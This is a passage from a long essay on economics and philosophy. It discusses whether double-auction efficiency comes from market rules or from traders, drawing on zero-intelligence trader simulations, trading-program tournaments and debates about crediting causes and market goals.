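Efficiency itself falls when traders need to plan. Miller adapted an experiment that he, Plott and Smith had run with people in 1977. Each period had a "Blue" season followed by a "Yellow" season with higher demand. Buyers could buy units in the Blue season and keep them for the Yellow one. Sellers had the same costs in both seasons and couldn't store anything.

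If nobody carried any units over, five units would trade at $1.40 in the Blue season and nine at $2.00 in the Yellow. The best plan is for buyers to purchase seven units in each season and carry four over, which makes the equilibrium price $1.70 in both seasons and the total surplus $15. People moved toward this plan without anyone telling them about it. In the first period they carried over only one unit, for an efficiency of 92.6%, and then noticed that prices rose in the Yellow season. In later periods, efficiency was between 95% and 100%.

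Miller kept the values and costs and replaced the human traders with ZI-C traders. The auction still cleared its order book after every trade, and a season lasted 1,000 random orders, which was almost certainly enough for every possible trade to happen. Average efficiency over 2,000 runs was only 87.7%. Prices were also wrong. In the most common outcome, with nine trades in the Blue season and three in the Yellow, Blue prices averaged slightly over $2.00. The price then crashed to $1.34 on the first Yellow trade and stayed low.

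A ZI-C buyer can't wait for a better price. If a unit will be worth $3.20 to it in the Yellow season, it will pay anything up to $3.20 in the Blue season, even though cheaper units will soon be available. Too many buyers stock up early, so even Blue sellers with costs of $1.85 or $2.00 make sales. By the Yellow season, most of the demand has gone, and sellers who could have supplied the same units for $1.40 or $1.55 may have no customers. Price priority can't prevent this displacement across time because the cheaper sellers aren't in the market yet.

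If traders had been unable to carry goods over and each season had reached its own equilibrium, the surplus would have been $3.00 in the Blue season and $10.80 in the Yellow, together 92% of the maximum. ZI-C traders did worse than that. People learned to gain several percentage points by carrying goods over, but the option didn't help random traders and may have made them worse off.

Miller's programs always bought their most valuable unit first, which pushed them towards the Yellow units. To address this possible objection, he ran another version in which each trader had a single unit per season, demand was the same in both seasons, and buyers had to fill their Blue demand first. With only one season, this market was 95.6% efficient and the average price was $1.71, almost exactly the equilibrium price. With two seasons, efficiency fell to 88.8%, and prices again started too high and then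 crashed. The single-season market had the same rules and the same kind of trader, so the need to plan probably caused the loss.

Extending the market to 25 seasons lowered average efficiency to 83.2%, and the best of 100 runs reached only 85.3%. Prices began at $2.04 and ended below $0.90. Nobody has run the 25-season version with people, so these results can't be compared with human ones.

Random traders may also do worse than people when markets are linked. Miller reports that when Sunder and several collaborators ran random traders through a series of linked markets, the results resembled the earlier ones, but efficiency was significantly lower than people typically achieve in comparable experiments.

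The 1993 result therefore generalises better for efficiency than for prices, and only to markets where traders gain nothing by waiting. Within a single season, random traders differ from human ones mostly in the prices they produce. When a purchase today affects what is worth buying tomorrow, random traders under the same auction rules and no-loss constraint leave more than a tenth of the surplus uncollected. Miller expects that a modest improvement to the tradersʼ program would again be enough, letting it shop around and plan one season ahead, but the auction itself doesn't provide that ability.

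## What happens to efficiency when traders pursue profit strategically

A little skill would have helped Miller's random traders, but skill can also reduce efficiency. A trader who holds out for a better price may earn more from each trade but miss some trades altogether, and both sides lose the gains from a missed trade. Rules that work well for random traders may therefore work badly for skilled profit-seekers.

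### One buyer and one seller

Suppose a buyer's value v and a seller's cost c are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each trader knows only their own number. The buyer submits one bid and the seller submits one ask at the same time, and any trade takes place halfway between the two.

If the buyer bid their value, v, and the seller asked their cost, c, they would make every worthwhile trade. But a buyer can lower the price by bidding less than v. The price is halfway between the bid and the ask, so a buyer with a value of 0.9 who bids 0.9 against an ask of 0.5 pays 0.70. Bidding 0.7 would lower the price to 0.60, and would lose the trade only if the ask were between 0.7 and 0.9. Sellers have the same reason to ask for more than their cost.

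In the standard solution, each trader's strategy is the best reply to the other's:

Buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

Seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The buyer's formula balances two effects of bidding slightly more. Raising a bid of b wins a few more trades, each worth v − b to the buyer, but it also adds half the increase to the price of every trade the buyer would have made anyway. Because the seller's asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, the two effects are equal when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

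With these strategies, the bid reaches the ask only if v − c ≥ 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 miss a trade worth 0.1. To find the average loss, write d for v − c, which has a probability density of 1 − d between 0 and 1:

Largest possible expected surplus = ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6

Expected surplus with strategic traders = ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

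The traders realize an expected surplus of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, so efficiency is about 84%. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but only those that would have created the least surplus.

Strategic traders can also do much worse. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and they almost never trade. Efficiency is then zero, even though nobody makes a loss and the auction enforces its rules perfectly.

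### A limit on any set of rules

Better rules can't eliminate this problem. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about one seller with one unit and one potential buyer. It assumes that:

- both traders care only about their expected profit;
- each knows their own value or cost but not the other's;
- the value and the cost are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range;
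- the two ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

Under these conditions, no trading procedure has an equilibrium in which every worthwhile trade happens, both traders expect to do at least as well as by staying out, and no outsider has to put in money. (In an equilibrium, neither trader could gain by changing strategy alone.) In the example with values and costs between 0 and 1, splitting the difference yields an expected gain from trade of 9/64, the most possible under any procedure that both traders would willingly join and that needs no outside money.

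Full efficiency is possible under some conditions. If the buyer's value were always above 0.6 and the seller's cost always below 0.4, a fixed price of 0.5 would produce every worthwhile trade. An outsider could also make every worthwhile trade happen by charging the buyer the seller's ask and paying the seller the buyer's bid. Neither trader could then get a better price by misreporting their value or cost, but the outsider would have to pay the difference on every trade.

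### A fair comparison with random traders

In the same auction, with a price ceiling of 1, a ZI-C buyer with value v and a ZI-C seller with cost c trade in one round with probability (v − c)²/(2v(1 − c)) when v is greater than c. Averaged over all values and costs, their efficiency is only about 23%, so strategic traders do far better when there is a single chance to trade.

More rounds change the comparison, as three pairs of traders show:

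| Value | Cost | Strategic traders, one round | ZI-C traders, one round | ZI-C traders, within 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Trade | 40% chance | Over 99% chance |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Trade | 11% chance | Over 99% chance |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | No trade | 2% chance | 81% chance |

If rounds are unlimited and cost nothing, ZI-C traders eventually make every worthwhile trade, so their efficiency is 100%. Strategic traders can't match this, because the theorem also covers procedures with many rounds. A buyer who expects the seller to accept less later has a reason to wait, as does a seller who expects the buyer to offer more. The limit doesn't apply to ZI-C traders because they never act on such expectations.

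Self-interest therefore raises efficiency in this market when opportunities to trade are scarce, and lowers it when they are plentiful and free. But assuming they are free is a strong assumption. The buyer with a value of 0.6 and the seller with a cost of 0.5 need 60 rounds on average to trade. If each round cost the pair a total of 0.002, they would expect to spend 0.12 on a trade worth 0.1.

### Why the loss shrinks in larger markets

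A lone buyer facing one seller can bid low without losing the unit to a rival. Suppose instead that 100 buyers have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, 100 sellers have costs spread the same way, and the operator collects all the orders before matching them. The equilibrium price is about 0.50. If a buyer with a value of 0.52 bids 0.45, several buyers with values just below 0.50 are likely to bid more, and one of them will take the unit. The buyer also has little to gain from bidding low, since one bid among 100 hardly moves the price.

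In 1994 Aldo Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Steven Williams proved that this protection grows quickly. With m buyers and m sellers who each want to trade one unit, the amount by which traders misstate their values and costs shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the share of surplus lost at least as fast as 1/m². The reasoning behind the square is roughly as follows:

1. If traders shade their orders by about 1/m, they miss only trades worth about 1/m or less.
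2. Only a few traders are that close to the margin, however large the market is, so the total loss is also about 1/m.
3. The total surplus grows in proportion to m, so the share lost is about 1/m².

Doubling the number of traders should therefore cut the percentage loss to about a quarter. This makes the two-person theorem a weak objection to the 1993 result, which came from markets with six buyers and six sellers. But the 1994 proof is for a synchronised auction, and economists understand continuous auctions less well. Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues (2023) wrote in *IEL-CDA Model* that no universally accepted theory of how prices form in continuous auctions had survived experimental testing.

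### The Santa Fe tournament

Without a full theory, researchers have run competitions between trading programs. The best known took place at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. It offered $10,000 in prize money, divided in proportion to each program's profits, so entrants had good reason to pursue profit. According to Palmer's documentation, Vernon Smith, Plott and Sunder all commented on the design.

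Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared the 30 programs that took part. (This is John Miller, not the Miller who studied two-season markets.) Economists submitted 15 of the programs and computer scientists submitted nine. The other entrants included mathematicians, an investment broker and a marketing professor.

The market was a synchronised double auction, which *The Santa Fe Institute Competition Environment* describes as alternating between two steps. In the first, all traders could post bids and asks at the same time. In the second, only the holders of the highest bid and the lowest ask could trade, by accepting each other's offer. Values and costs stayed the same for several periods and could then change.

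The winner, by the economist Todd Kaplan, was a simple rule of thumb that beat programs with statistical forecasts, explicit optimisation and learning algorithms. It waited while others bargained and then took the deal. In the version that Brewer and Ratan (2017), in *The Double Auction Market and Inequality*, later simulated, a buyer accepts the best ask if it is profitable and at least one of these conditions holds:

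- The gap between the best bid and the best ask is no more than 10.
- The ask is no higher than the lowest price of the previous period.
- The period is nearly over.

Suppose a buyer with a value of 90 waits while other traders bring the best bid up to 50 and the best ask down to 58, then bids 58 and gains 32. The ask fell to 58 because other buyers raised their bids and sellers undercut each other. The waiting buyer benefited without revealing anything or making an offer that others could exploit.

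In a working paper on the tournaments, Miller, Palmer and Rust reported that prices typically converged to equilibrium and allocations were nearly 100% efficient, even though every program was trying to outdo the others. This result supports the fourth premise better than more simulations with identical random traders would, because the programs came from many authors and followed very different strategies. However, most of the programs made offers, and the winning program needed those offers.

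### When too many traders wait

Brewer and Ratan tested what happens when waiting becomes common. Their continuous double auctions had 20 buyers and 20 sellers with three units each, and they replaced a growing share of ZI-C traders with Kaplan's program. They ran 10,000 periods of each mix in two markets with the same total supply and demand. In one market, every trader would earn the same profit at the equilibrium price. In the other, profits would range from 110 to 300. These are the average efficiencies implied by their estimates:

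| Share of traders who wait | Efficiency, equal profits | Efficiency, unequal profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 98% | 98% |
| 20% | 96% | 94% |
| 30% | 91% | 86% |
| 50% | 76% | 68% |
| 70% | 45% | 41% |
| 95% | 7% | 7% |

When 95% of traders waited, only one buyer and one seller still made offers. They had three units each, so the market could produce at most six trades, compared with 40 or 41 at equilibrium. The waiting traders tried to trade before the period ended, but almost no offers were left to accept.

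These traders never made a loss, and the auction rules were the same in every row, so the results directly contradict the idea that a double auction is efficient with any traders who avoid losses. Efficiency also requires traders to make offers, which ZI-C traders always do because their program leaves them no alternative. Brewer and Ratan conclude that Gode and Sunder's claim that human motives and abilities are of secondary importance doesn't extend to markets where most traders aren't zero-intelligence traders.

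Average prices did not reveal the loss of efficiency, because they stayed between 249 and 251 in every mix of traders, close to the equilibrium price of 250, even when the surplus nearly disappeared.

A collapse this severe may be unlikely in practice, because people free to change strategy would probably notice that waiting had stopped working and give it up long before the market failed. In the market with equal profits, once waiting traders made up 20% of the market, they earned less than ZI-C traders, while efficiency was still about 96%. Brewer and Ratan's traders couldn't change strategy. The simulation also assigned the waiting program first to the traders best placed to profit from it, to make its effect as large as possible.

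### Copying the winner

In *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, Posada and López-Paredes (2008) let 10 buyers and 10 sellers switch between Kaplan's program, ZIP (which adjusts a profit margin) and Gjerstad and Dickhaut's belief-learning program.

When strategies were fixed, efficiency was near 100% in markets made up mostly of ZIP or belief-learning traders. It fell once more than half the traders used Kaplan's program and approached zero as that share approached 100%. Unlike in Brewer and Ratan's markets, Kaplan's program earned more than the other two in every mix. The difference may arise because ZIP and belief-learning traders offer better terms when nobody accepts their orders, which rewards waiting, whereas ZI-C traders don't respond to unaccepted orders.

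Posada and López-Paredes then compared two ways for traders to choose a program. Imitators who earned less than the market average could switch to whichever program had earned the most in the previous period. The others used only their own experience, checking whether a different program's orders would have earned them more at the prices they had seen.

Imitation spread Kaplan's program through the market and reduced efficiency. Traders who relied on their own experience moved away from the mixes dominated by waiting, and efficiency rose. Their prices also varied less. After 15 periods with symmetric supply and demand, the standard deviation was 2.2% of the equilibrium price, compared with 5.7% among imitators. With flat supply, the figures were 2.2% and 9.3%.

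The imitators had more information, since they could see what everyone else's strategy earned. But they copied a strategy whose profits depended on other traders not using it. Both groups pursued profit in the same auction, so the difference in efficiency came from how they learned.

### Programs that learn to beat random traders

A strategy's success can also depend on the market used to test it. In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Cliff ran more than 3.4 million simulated sessions with a program that many researchers considered the best available. The program did well when supply and demand were stable, but when they varied continuously, it routinely earned less than ZIP and less than a program that improved on the best price by a penny whenever it could without risking a loss.

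Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, asked how much a trader could gain by abandoning zero-intelligence play. They simulated 16 traders and a market maker, a program that continually offers to buy and sell. Each trader demanded a random profit from a preset range, but most versions would accept a standing offer that gave them at least half of that profit. This made them less naive than the 1993 traders.

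Wright and Wellman prepared ten versions of this program and searched for stable mixes, in which no trader would gain by switching to another of the versions available. They found 20 such mixes across different subsets of the ten. Against each mix, they trained one trader by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that bring higher rewards. The trained trader could switch between the ten versions depending on market conditions, such as recent prices and the profit available from an immediate trade.

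In all 20 mixes, a trained trader could earn more by departing from zero-intelligence play, so that play was never fully stable. But the gain could be small. In one mix drawn from all ten versions, the trained trader averaged a profit of 468.1 instead of 461.8, or 1.4% more. Choosing a badly tuned random strategy could reduce profit by more than that. The trained traders usually asked for slightly less profit than the others, which made a trade more likely, and held out for more when prices were favourable.

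When Wright and Wellman removed the other traders' ability to accept a good standing offer, the average gain from learning rose from 4.7 to 10.9. They conclude that well-tuned zero-intelligence traders are a reasonable model for studying these auctions. That is a narrower claim than Gode and Sunder's, because the tuning selects strategies for profit. Wright and Wellman measured what one trader gained while the other traders' strategies stayed the same, and Kaplan's program was profitable under those conditions too. They didn't test whether the market would remain efficient if every trader learned.

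## Can efficiency be credited to the rules rather than the traders?

Gode and Sunder wrote in 1993 that a double auction's efficiency came "largely" from its structure, and in 2022 Sunder called efficiency "predominantly" a function of the rules. Both words imply that the rules deserve more of the credit than the traders. Simulations can show how efficiency changes when the rules or the traders change, but we can't necessarily use those results to divide the credit between them.

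### Keeping the rules and changing the traders

The argument for the rules works by substitution. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the method. Researchers model a market's rules accurately, fill the market with traders that have no strategy, and see which features of real markets remain. Any feature that disappears must have depended at least partly on strategy. Applied to the 1993 experiment, the argument is:

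1. A double auction with human traders is nearly fully efficient.
2. It is still nearly fully efficient when ZI-C traders replace the humans.
3. ZI-C traders don't learn, remember or pursue profit.
4. A double auction can therefore be nearly fully efficient without learning, memory or the pursuit of profit.

This conclusion follows, at least for the markets tested, but it doesn't follow that the rules produce the efficiency. The human and ZI-C markets had the same values and costs as well as the same rules. The ZI-C traders also never made a loss, and the humans presumably tried not to. Efficiency may depend on these things as much as on the auction.

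Replacing the human traders with programs also changed the length of the trading period. Ladley reports that the humans had four minutes to trade, while the programs had 30 seconds. Since a computer can submit orders much faster than a person, the random traders may still have needed many more attempts to reach the same result.

Replacing people with random traders also doesn't show that intelligence contributed nothing when people were trading. Suppose a house has a stove and an electric heater that switches on whenever the stove goes out. If someone removes the stove, the house stays warm, but the stove heated it before. People and random traders may reach 99% efficiency in different ways, people by learning what prices to expect and random traders by trying again and again. The experiments by Brewer and colleagues make this plausible, because prices settled down when people traded in a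 market where ZI-C prices never did.

### Keeping the rules and removing the constraint

Gjerstad and Shachat draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. ZI-U traders did much worse than ZI-C traders under the same auction rules, so the traders' behaviour must have caused the difference.

Ladley treats this comparison as a measure of the market mechanism's effect. That only makes sense if the no-loss constraint is part of the mechanism.

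Efficiency can't be credited solely to traders' avoidance of losses either, because traders who avoid losses still depend on the rules. In LiCalzi and colleagues' simulations, efficiency with ZI-C traders fell by about 41 percentage points when the market stopped clearing its order book. Removing the constraint against losses in Market 4 lowered efficiency by 49 points.

Gode and Sunder made a more careful claim in the abstract of their 1997 paper, that rules cause high efficiency "when individuals remain within the confines of these rules". Tubaro also quotes a footnote from that paper: "Rules are meaningful only if individuals follow them". If avoiding losses is one of the rules, the claim is about both rules and behaviour, and it fits the evidence better than "predominantly" does.

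### Rules and traders in one table

Suppose the small market with values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 has no auction, and each buyer meets one seller at random. If every pair has to trade, efficiency is 33%, as before. If pairs can refuse losing trades, 15 of the 25 possible pairs trade if they meet, and their gains add up to 55. Each pair has a one in five chance of meeting, so the expected surplus is 11 out of a possible 15, or 73%.

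The table combines these calculations with results from the simulations and experiments. "No figure" means that none of the studies described so far gives an efficiency for that combination.

| Rules | Random traders who may make losses | Random traders who avoid losses | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gode and Sunder's double auction | 49–90% | 97–99.9% | 90–100% |
| Double auction with one order per trader | No figure | 50% | No figure |
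| Trading in pairs, without an auction | 33% (calculated) | 73% in the small market, 91% in Bergstrom's example (both calculated) | Frequent excess trading, but no figure |
| Allocation by lot, with no right to refuse | Can be negative (calculated) | Impossible, as traders can't refuse a loss | Same as for random traders |

The rows use different values and costs, so the gap between two rows doesn't measure the effect of the rules alone. But the table shows that avoiding losses can matter a great deal without an auction. In the small market, it adds 40 points when buyers and sellers meet at random.

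There is only one column for people because experimenters can let people make losses but can't easily make them as indifferent to losses as ZI-U traders are. Kagel, Harstad and Levin let people bid more than an item was worth to them, but those people still had a reason not to.

### Why the credit has no fixed shares

A rectangle 8 metres long and 5 metres wide has an area of 40 square metres. It makes no sense to ask how many of those square metres come from the length and how many from the width, because each metre of length adds more area when the rectangle is wider.

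Comparing a rectangle with a smaller one doesn't always show how much of the extra area is due to length, because the answer can depend on which dimension grows first. A rectangle 8 metres long and 5 metres wide has an area of 40 square metres, 22 more than one 6 metres long and 3 metres wide. If the smaller rectangle's length grows first, the extra length adds 6 square metres and the extra width then adds 16. If its width grows first, the width adds 12 and the length then adds 10.

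Rules and traders can interact in the same way. Suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 1, and nine others value it at 0.1. The seller either picks a buyer by lot or accepts the highest bid. The buyers bid at random, either up to 1 regardless of their value or only up to their value. Expected efficiency is:

| How the seller chooses | Buyers bid up to 1 | Buyers bid up to their value |
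|---|---|---|
| By lot | 19% | 19% |
| Highest bid | 19% | 92% |

Price priority alone does not raise efficiency here, because the bids are unrelated to the buyers' values. The no-loss constraint alone does not raise it either, because the seller ignores the bids. Together they raise efficiency by 73 points, so whichever rule is added second appears to produce the whole improvement.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors, which would give both factors 36.5 points. That may be a fair way to divide the credit, but it's a convention, and neither factor achieves anything here without the other.

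Interactions also appear in less artificial markets. In Sunder and Tan's simulations, errors of up to 20% in both the no-loss constraint and matching reduced efficiency by 8.3 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar point in 1974 about analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a result among its possible causes. Researchers had used it to estimate how much of the variation in a human trait came from genes and how much from the environment. Lewontin argued that these estimates hold only for the mix of genes and environments in the sample and don't reveal how the causes work. He wrote that if two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid, but we can't do this if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

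In the example with ten buyers, the share of the variation in efficiency credited to each factor depends heavily on the sample. Suppose a researcher studies many such markets, half with price priority and half without, and buyers avoid losses in 90% of each group. Analysis of variance would attribute 82% of the variation in efficiency to price priority, 9% to the no-loss constraint, and the rest to their interaction. If instead 90% of the markets used price priority and buyers avoided losses in half of each group, the first two figures would swap, even though the auction and the buyers work the same way in both samples.

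Gode and Sunder's estimate that human abilities have only a second-order effect depends on the sample in the same way. Differences between traders look small when humans are compared with ZI-C traders, but large when they are compared with ZI-U traders.

### A narrower claim

The experiments support crediting efficiency to the rules for a specified range of traders. In four of Gode and Sunder's five markets, replacing humans with traders who choose prices at random but avoid losses made little difference to efficiency.

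Sunder and Karim Jamal also simulated asset markets where traders had imperfect information about what the asset would pay. Some traders revised their beliefs using the laws of probability, while others used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. According to Sunder, prices converged to the same equilibrium in both cases. This result is about equilibrium rather than efficiency, but it suggests that a market can tolerate errors of judgement as well as random bidding.

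The range still excludes traders who ignore losses, and markets where most traders wait for others to make offers. It also depends on the market, since random traders did worse when they needed to plan for a later season. Sunder adds that efficiency falls in linked markets if traders hold stocks of goods between those markets.

Stating the result this way lets us give the rules some credit, because some rules work well with a wider range of traders than others do. In the earlier market with one buyer and one seller, strategic traders were about 61 points more efficient than ZI-C traders after a single round. If rounds are unlimited and free, and strategic traders use the same single-round strategies and then stop, the gap is only 16 points, in favour of the ZI-C traders. This change in the gap is an effect of the rules, and we can measure it without dividing the credit for efficiency between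 rules and traders.

Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, give examples from outside economics where differences in strategy matter little. Drivers anticipate what others will do, but researchers can explain much of traffic's behaviour by treating it as a fluid, because roads and reaction times leave drivers few choices. After several hundred people died in a crush at the Hajj in 2006, researchers analysed video of the crowd and found waves of pressure like those in a moving mass of grains. Their findings led to changes in crowd control, and the next year's pilgrimage was safe.

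People in a very dense crowd have almost no freedom to move, whereas traders in a double auction can choose when to make an offer and at what price. Farmer and Geanakoplos accept that understanding a double auction requires attention to both its structure and the traders' strategies.

### Competition in place of psychology

Some philosophers and social scientists also explain behaviour by people's circumstances instead of their thoughts. In 1994, the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn applied this idea to rational choice theory, which explains people's actions as the best way to get what they want. In their view, as summarised in Protevi's (2016) *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, the theory works best when circumstances severely limit people's choices. Most philosophers had understood it as a theory about what goes on in people's heads.

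Satz and Ferejohn's main example is a firm in a competitive market. Suppose one owner wants to get rich and another wants to keep the family business alive for her children. Both have to control costs or go bankrupt, so an economist can predict what they will do without knowing their motives. Satz and Ferejohn argue that a psychological explanation can leave out why people with different motives behave alike, though they don't deny that beliefs and desires exist and cause actions.

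The 1993 experiment goes further than Satz and Ferejohn in one respect. They expect people under competitive pressure to act as if they were maximising something, such as profit. ZI-C traders don't, since they often fail to accept a bargain on display. Their markets are still efficient, so a market can reach an efficient allocation without competition making individuals behave as if they were rational.

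Ferejohn's *Rational Choice Theory and Social Explanation* (2002) discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's objection that a genuine causal explanation of an action has to follow how the person actually deliberated. The pressure to avoid bankruptcy explains why most surviving dealers would turn down a unit at 95, but not what a particular dealer was thinking when she did. She may have refused because she disliked the seller. Satz and Ferejohn can reply that why most surviving dealers would refuse and why this one did are different questions, and that economists studying efficiency usually need to answer only the first.

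A more serious problem with applying their view to auctions is that competition rewards profit, which isn't the same as efficiency. In Posada and López-Paredes's simulations, as traders copied the most profitable program, more of them waited for other people's offers, and the market became less efficient. Competitive pressure may explain why a strategy spreads, but economists still have to examine its effect on the market.

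### Institutions that reduce the need to think

The philosopher Andy Clark discussed zero-intelligence traders and the work of Satz and Ferejohn in his 1997 book *Being There*. He argued that people rely on tools, routines and institutions, which he called scaffolding, to solve problems too hard to work out in their heads. A person doing long multiplication on paper, for example, needs only to multiply single digits, carry and add. Clark thought that a competitive market could provide enough scaffolding for individual psychology to matter little, but that psychology mattered more where the scaffolding was weak, as when a consumer chooses among products in a shop.

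This description is literally true of part of the double auction. Selling to the highest of ten bidders requires comparing ten bids, which an exchange's computer can do for the seller. But the traders, or the people they trade for, still have to work out what the good is worth to them.

The main objection is that an institution can make reasoning unnecessary without doing any reasoning. A speed bump slows down drivers who never think about safety, but it doesn't think about safety for them. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa later made a related objection to Clark's broader theory of the mind, arguing that an object isn't part of someone's thinking just because it affects that thinking. This doesn't refute Clark's more modest claim that people may need less intelligence in a well-organised market, which can be true whether or not the market is part of anyone's reasoning.

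### Markets as automata

Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, wanted economists to study markets rather than traders. Tubaro groups him with Sunder as a critic of the detailed study of individual behaviour. In *Machine Dreams* (2002) and later work, Mirowski proposed treating each type of market as an automaton, an abstract machine that moves from one state to another according to fixed rules. Economists could then compare markets by what each market can compute, and leave the study of minds to psychologists.

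A simple double auction fits this description well. Its state is the best bid and the best ask. If the best bid is 2 and the best ask is 11, a new bid of 7 changes the state to 7 and 11. If an ask of 6 then arrives, the market records a trade at 7 and clears both prices. The process doesn't depend on who sent the orders or why.

But efficiency does depend on who sent the orders. If the bid of 7 came from a buyer with a value of 10 and the ask of 6 from a seller with a cost of 3, the trade creates a surplus of 7. If the buyer's value was 2 and the seller's cost was 9, the trade destroys 7. The automaton goes through the same states in both cases, so a theory that covers only the automaton can't distinguish them. Mirowski's approach is better suited to questions that economists can answer from the orders alone, such as how wide the gap between the best bid and ask will be.

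## Whose objective is efficiency: the traders', the rules' or the designer's?

Even if economists agreed that a double auction's rules account for most of its efficiency, it wouldn't follow that efficiency is the rules' objective. That conclusion requires a further premise, which readers sometimes add to Gode and Sunder's argument, that whatever reliably produces an outcome has that outcome as its objective.

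A market can reliably produce a result without having that result as its objective. In LiCalzi and colleagues' simulations, clearing the order book reliably produced cancelled orders, which nobody would call the market's objective. One of Sunder's own comparisons supports the same point. Many of the bright colours in birds' feathers come from the arrangement of tiny fibres rather than from pigment, so a crushed feather turns dull brown or grey. Efficiency may also depend on structure, but that doesn't make it an objective, any more than colour is an objective of the feather.

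"The market's objective" can mean at least four different things, which are easy to tell apart in a heated house:

| Meaning | In a heated house | Question for a double auction |
|---|---|---|
| What someone intends | The owner wants a lower heating bill | Does anyone aim at efficiency? |
| What a device is for | The thermostat is for controlling the temperature | Did people make or keep the rules for the sake of efficiency? |
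| What a system steers towards | The heating steers towards 20°C | Does the auction correct departures from efficiency? |
| What an observer measures | A researcher measures the humidity | Whose benefit does surplus record? |

### What the traders want

ZI-C traders refuse losses but have no other aim. Human traders want to make money, which sometimes conflicts with efficiency. In the small market with values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, suppose the seller with a cost of 7 reaches the buyer with a value of 10 first and sells at 8.50, gaining 1.50. If this shuts out the seller with a cost of 5, the total surplus falls from 15 to 13, but a seller who wants profit has no reason to hold back.

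A public-spirited seller would find it hard to do better, because traders can't see each other's costs. To know that the sale reduced the surplus, the seller would have to know that someone with a cost of 5 was still waiting. The economist Herbert Simon (1996), following Hayek, argues in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that the main advantage of markets is that people can make useful decisions while knowing little beyond the prices of what they buy and the costs of what they make.

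People who trade in a double auction usually aren't trying to make the market efficient. The random traders' lack of any aim, which makes the 1993 experiment seem so strange, therefore matters less here than it might appear to.

### Whether the auction steers towards efficiency

The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a test of goal-directedness in two lectures in 1977. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains its two parts. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach a certain state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. The human body, for example, keeps the concentration of water in the blood at about 90%. If someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys remove it faster and the muscles change the rate at which they release it.

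The double auction is fairly plastic. Different random draws take ZI-C traders through different sequences of trades, and most sequences end near the largest possible surplus. The allocation also changes when values do. If the buyer with a value of 2 has a value of 12 in the next period, the largest possible surplus rises from 15 to 21, and the buyer with a value of 6 should now go without. Nobody announces this, but the units tend to go to the buyers with values of 12, 10 and 8, because one buyer can now bid up to 12 and price priority favours high bids.

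Persistence is more doubtful. When the seller with a cost of 7 displaces the seller with a cost of 5, the auction doesn't recover the lost 2. The rules can't detect the loss, because they match orders without using anyone's costs, and the trade is final. Everyone starts again in the next period, when the same loss can recur.

Resale could recover some of these losses. Sunder describes the equivalent for sellers, which he also excludes from his analysis. A seller who has displaced a lower-cost one could buy the unit from that seller instead of producing it. In this example, the seller with a cost of 7 could pay the other seller 6 to supply the unit. Each would gain 1, and the market would recover the whole loss. A market that allowed such deals would pass Nagel's test more convincingly than the one in the 1993 experiment.

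The best case for calling efficiency the auction's goal is that the auction prevents many mistakes. If the buyer with a value of 4 holds the best bid at 3.50, the buyer with a value of 10 can still outbid them, so the lower-value buyer often doesn't displace the higher-value one. Treating efficiency as a goal also helps with prediction. Simon points out that if we know a system's surroundings and what it is adapted to achieve, we can often predict its behaviour while knowing very little about its inner workings. An economist who assumes that a double auction maximises surplus will usually be right about who trades.

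However, many things behave this way without having goals. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any small push. Bedau uses it as a counterexample to Nagel's test, since hardly anyone would say the marble and the bowl have a goal.

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the correction come from the way the system is put together and not from laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, whose weighted arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The double auction passes this version of the test too. If traders' bids have no connection to their values, as with ZI-U traders, a buyer with any value can win. But Bedau replies that the marble also passes, because if someone shatters the bowl, nothing brings the marble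 back to the centre. He also argues that an observer's interest can't give a system a goal. The bowl doesn't gain a goal because someone cares where the marble ends up, and by the same reasoning economists' interest in efficiency doesn't make it the auction's goal.

Markets under strain may be more revealing. Simon observes that a bridge in normal use is just a level surface, and that we learn about its materials only when someone overloads it. Brewer and Ratan strained the double auction by filling it with traders who waited for other people's offers. Efficiency collapsed, but the auction kept matching the few orders that arrived. Gode and Sunder's price ceiling wasted surplus, but the market kept rejecting every bid above the ceiling.

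In all these markets, the auction makes a trade whenever a bid meets an ask. If it steers towards any state, it is one in which the best displayed bid is below the best ask. The auction restores that state every time a new order disturbs it, whatever kind of trader submitted the order. Reaching that state produces an efficient allocation only if the orders carry enough information about values and costs and the right traders submit them.

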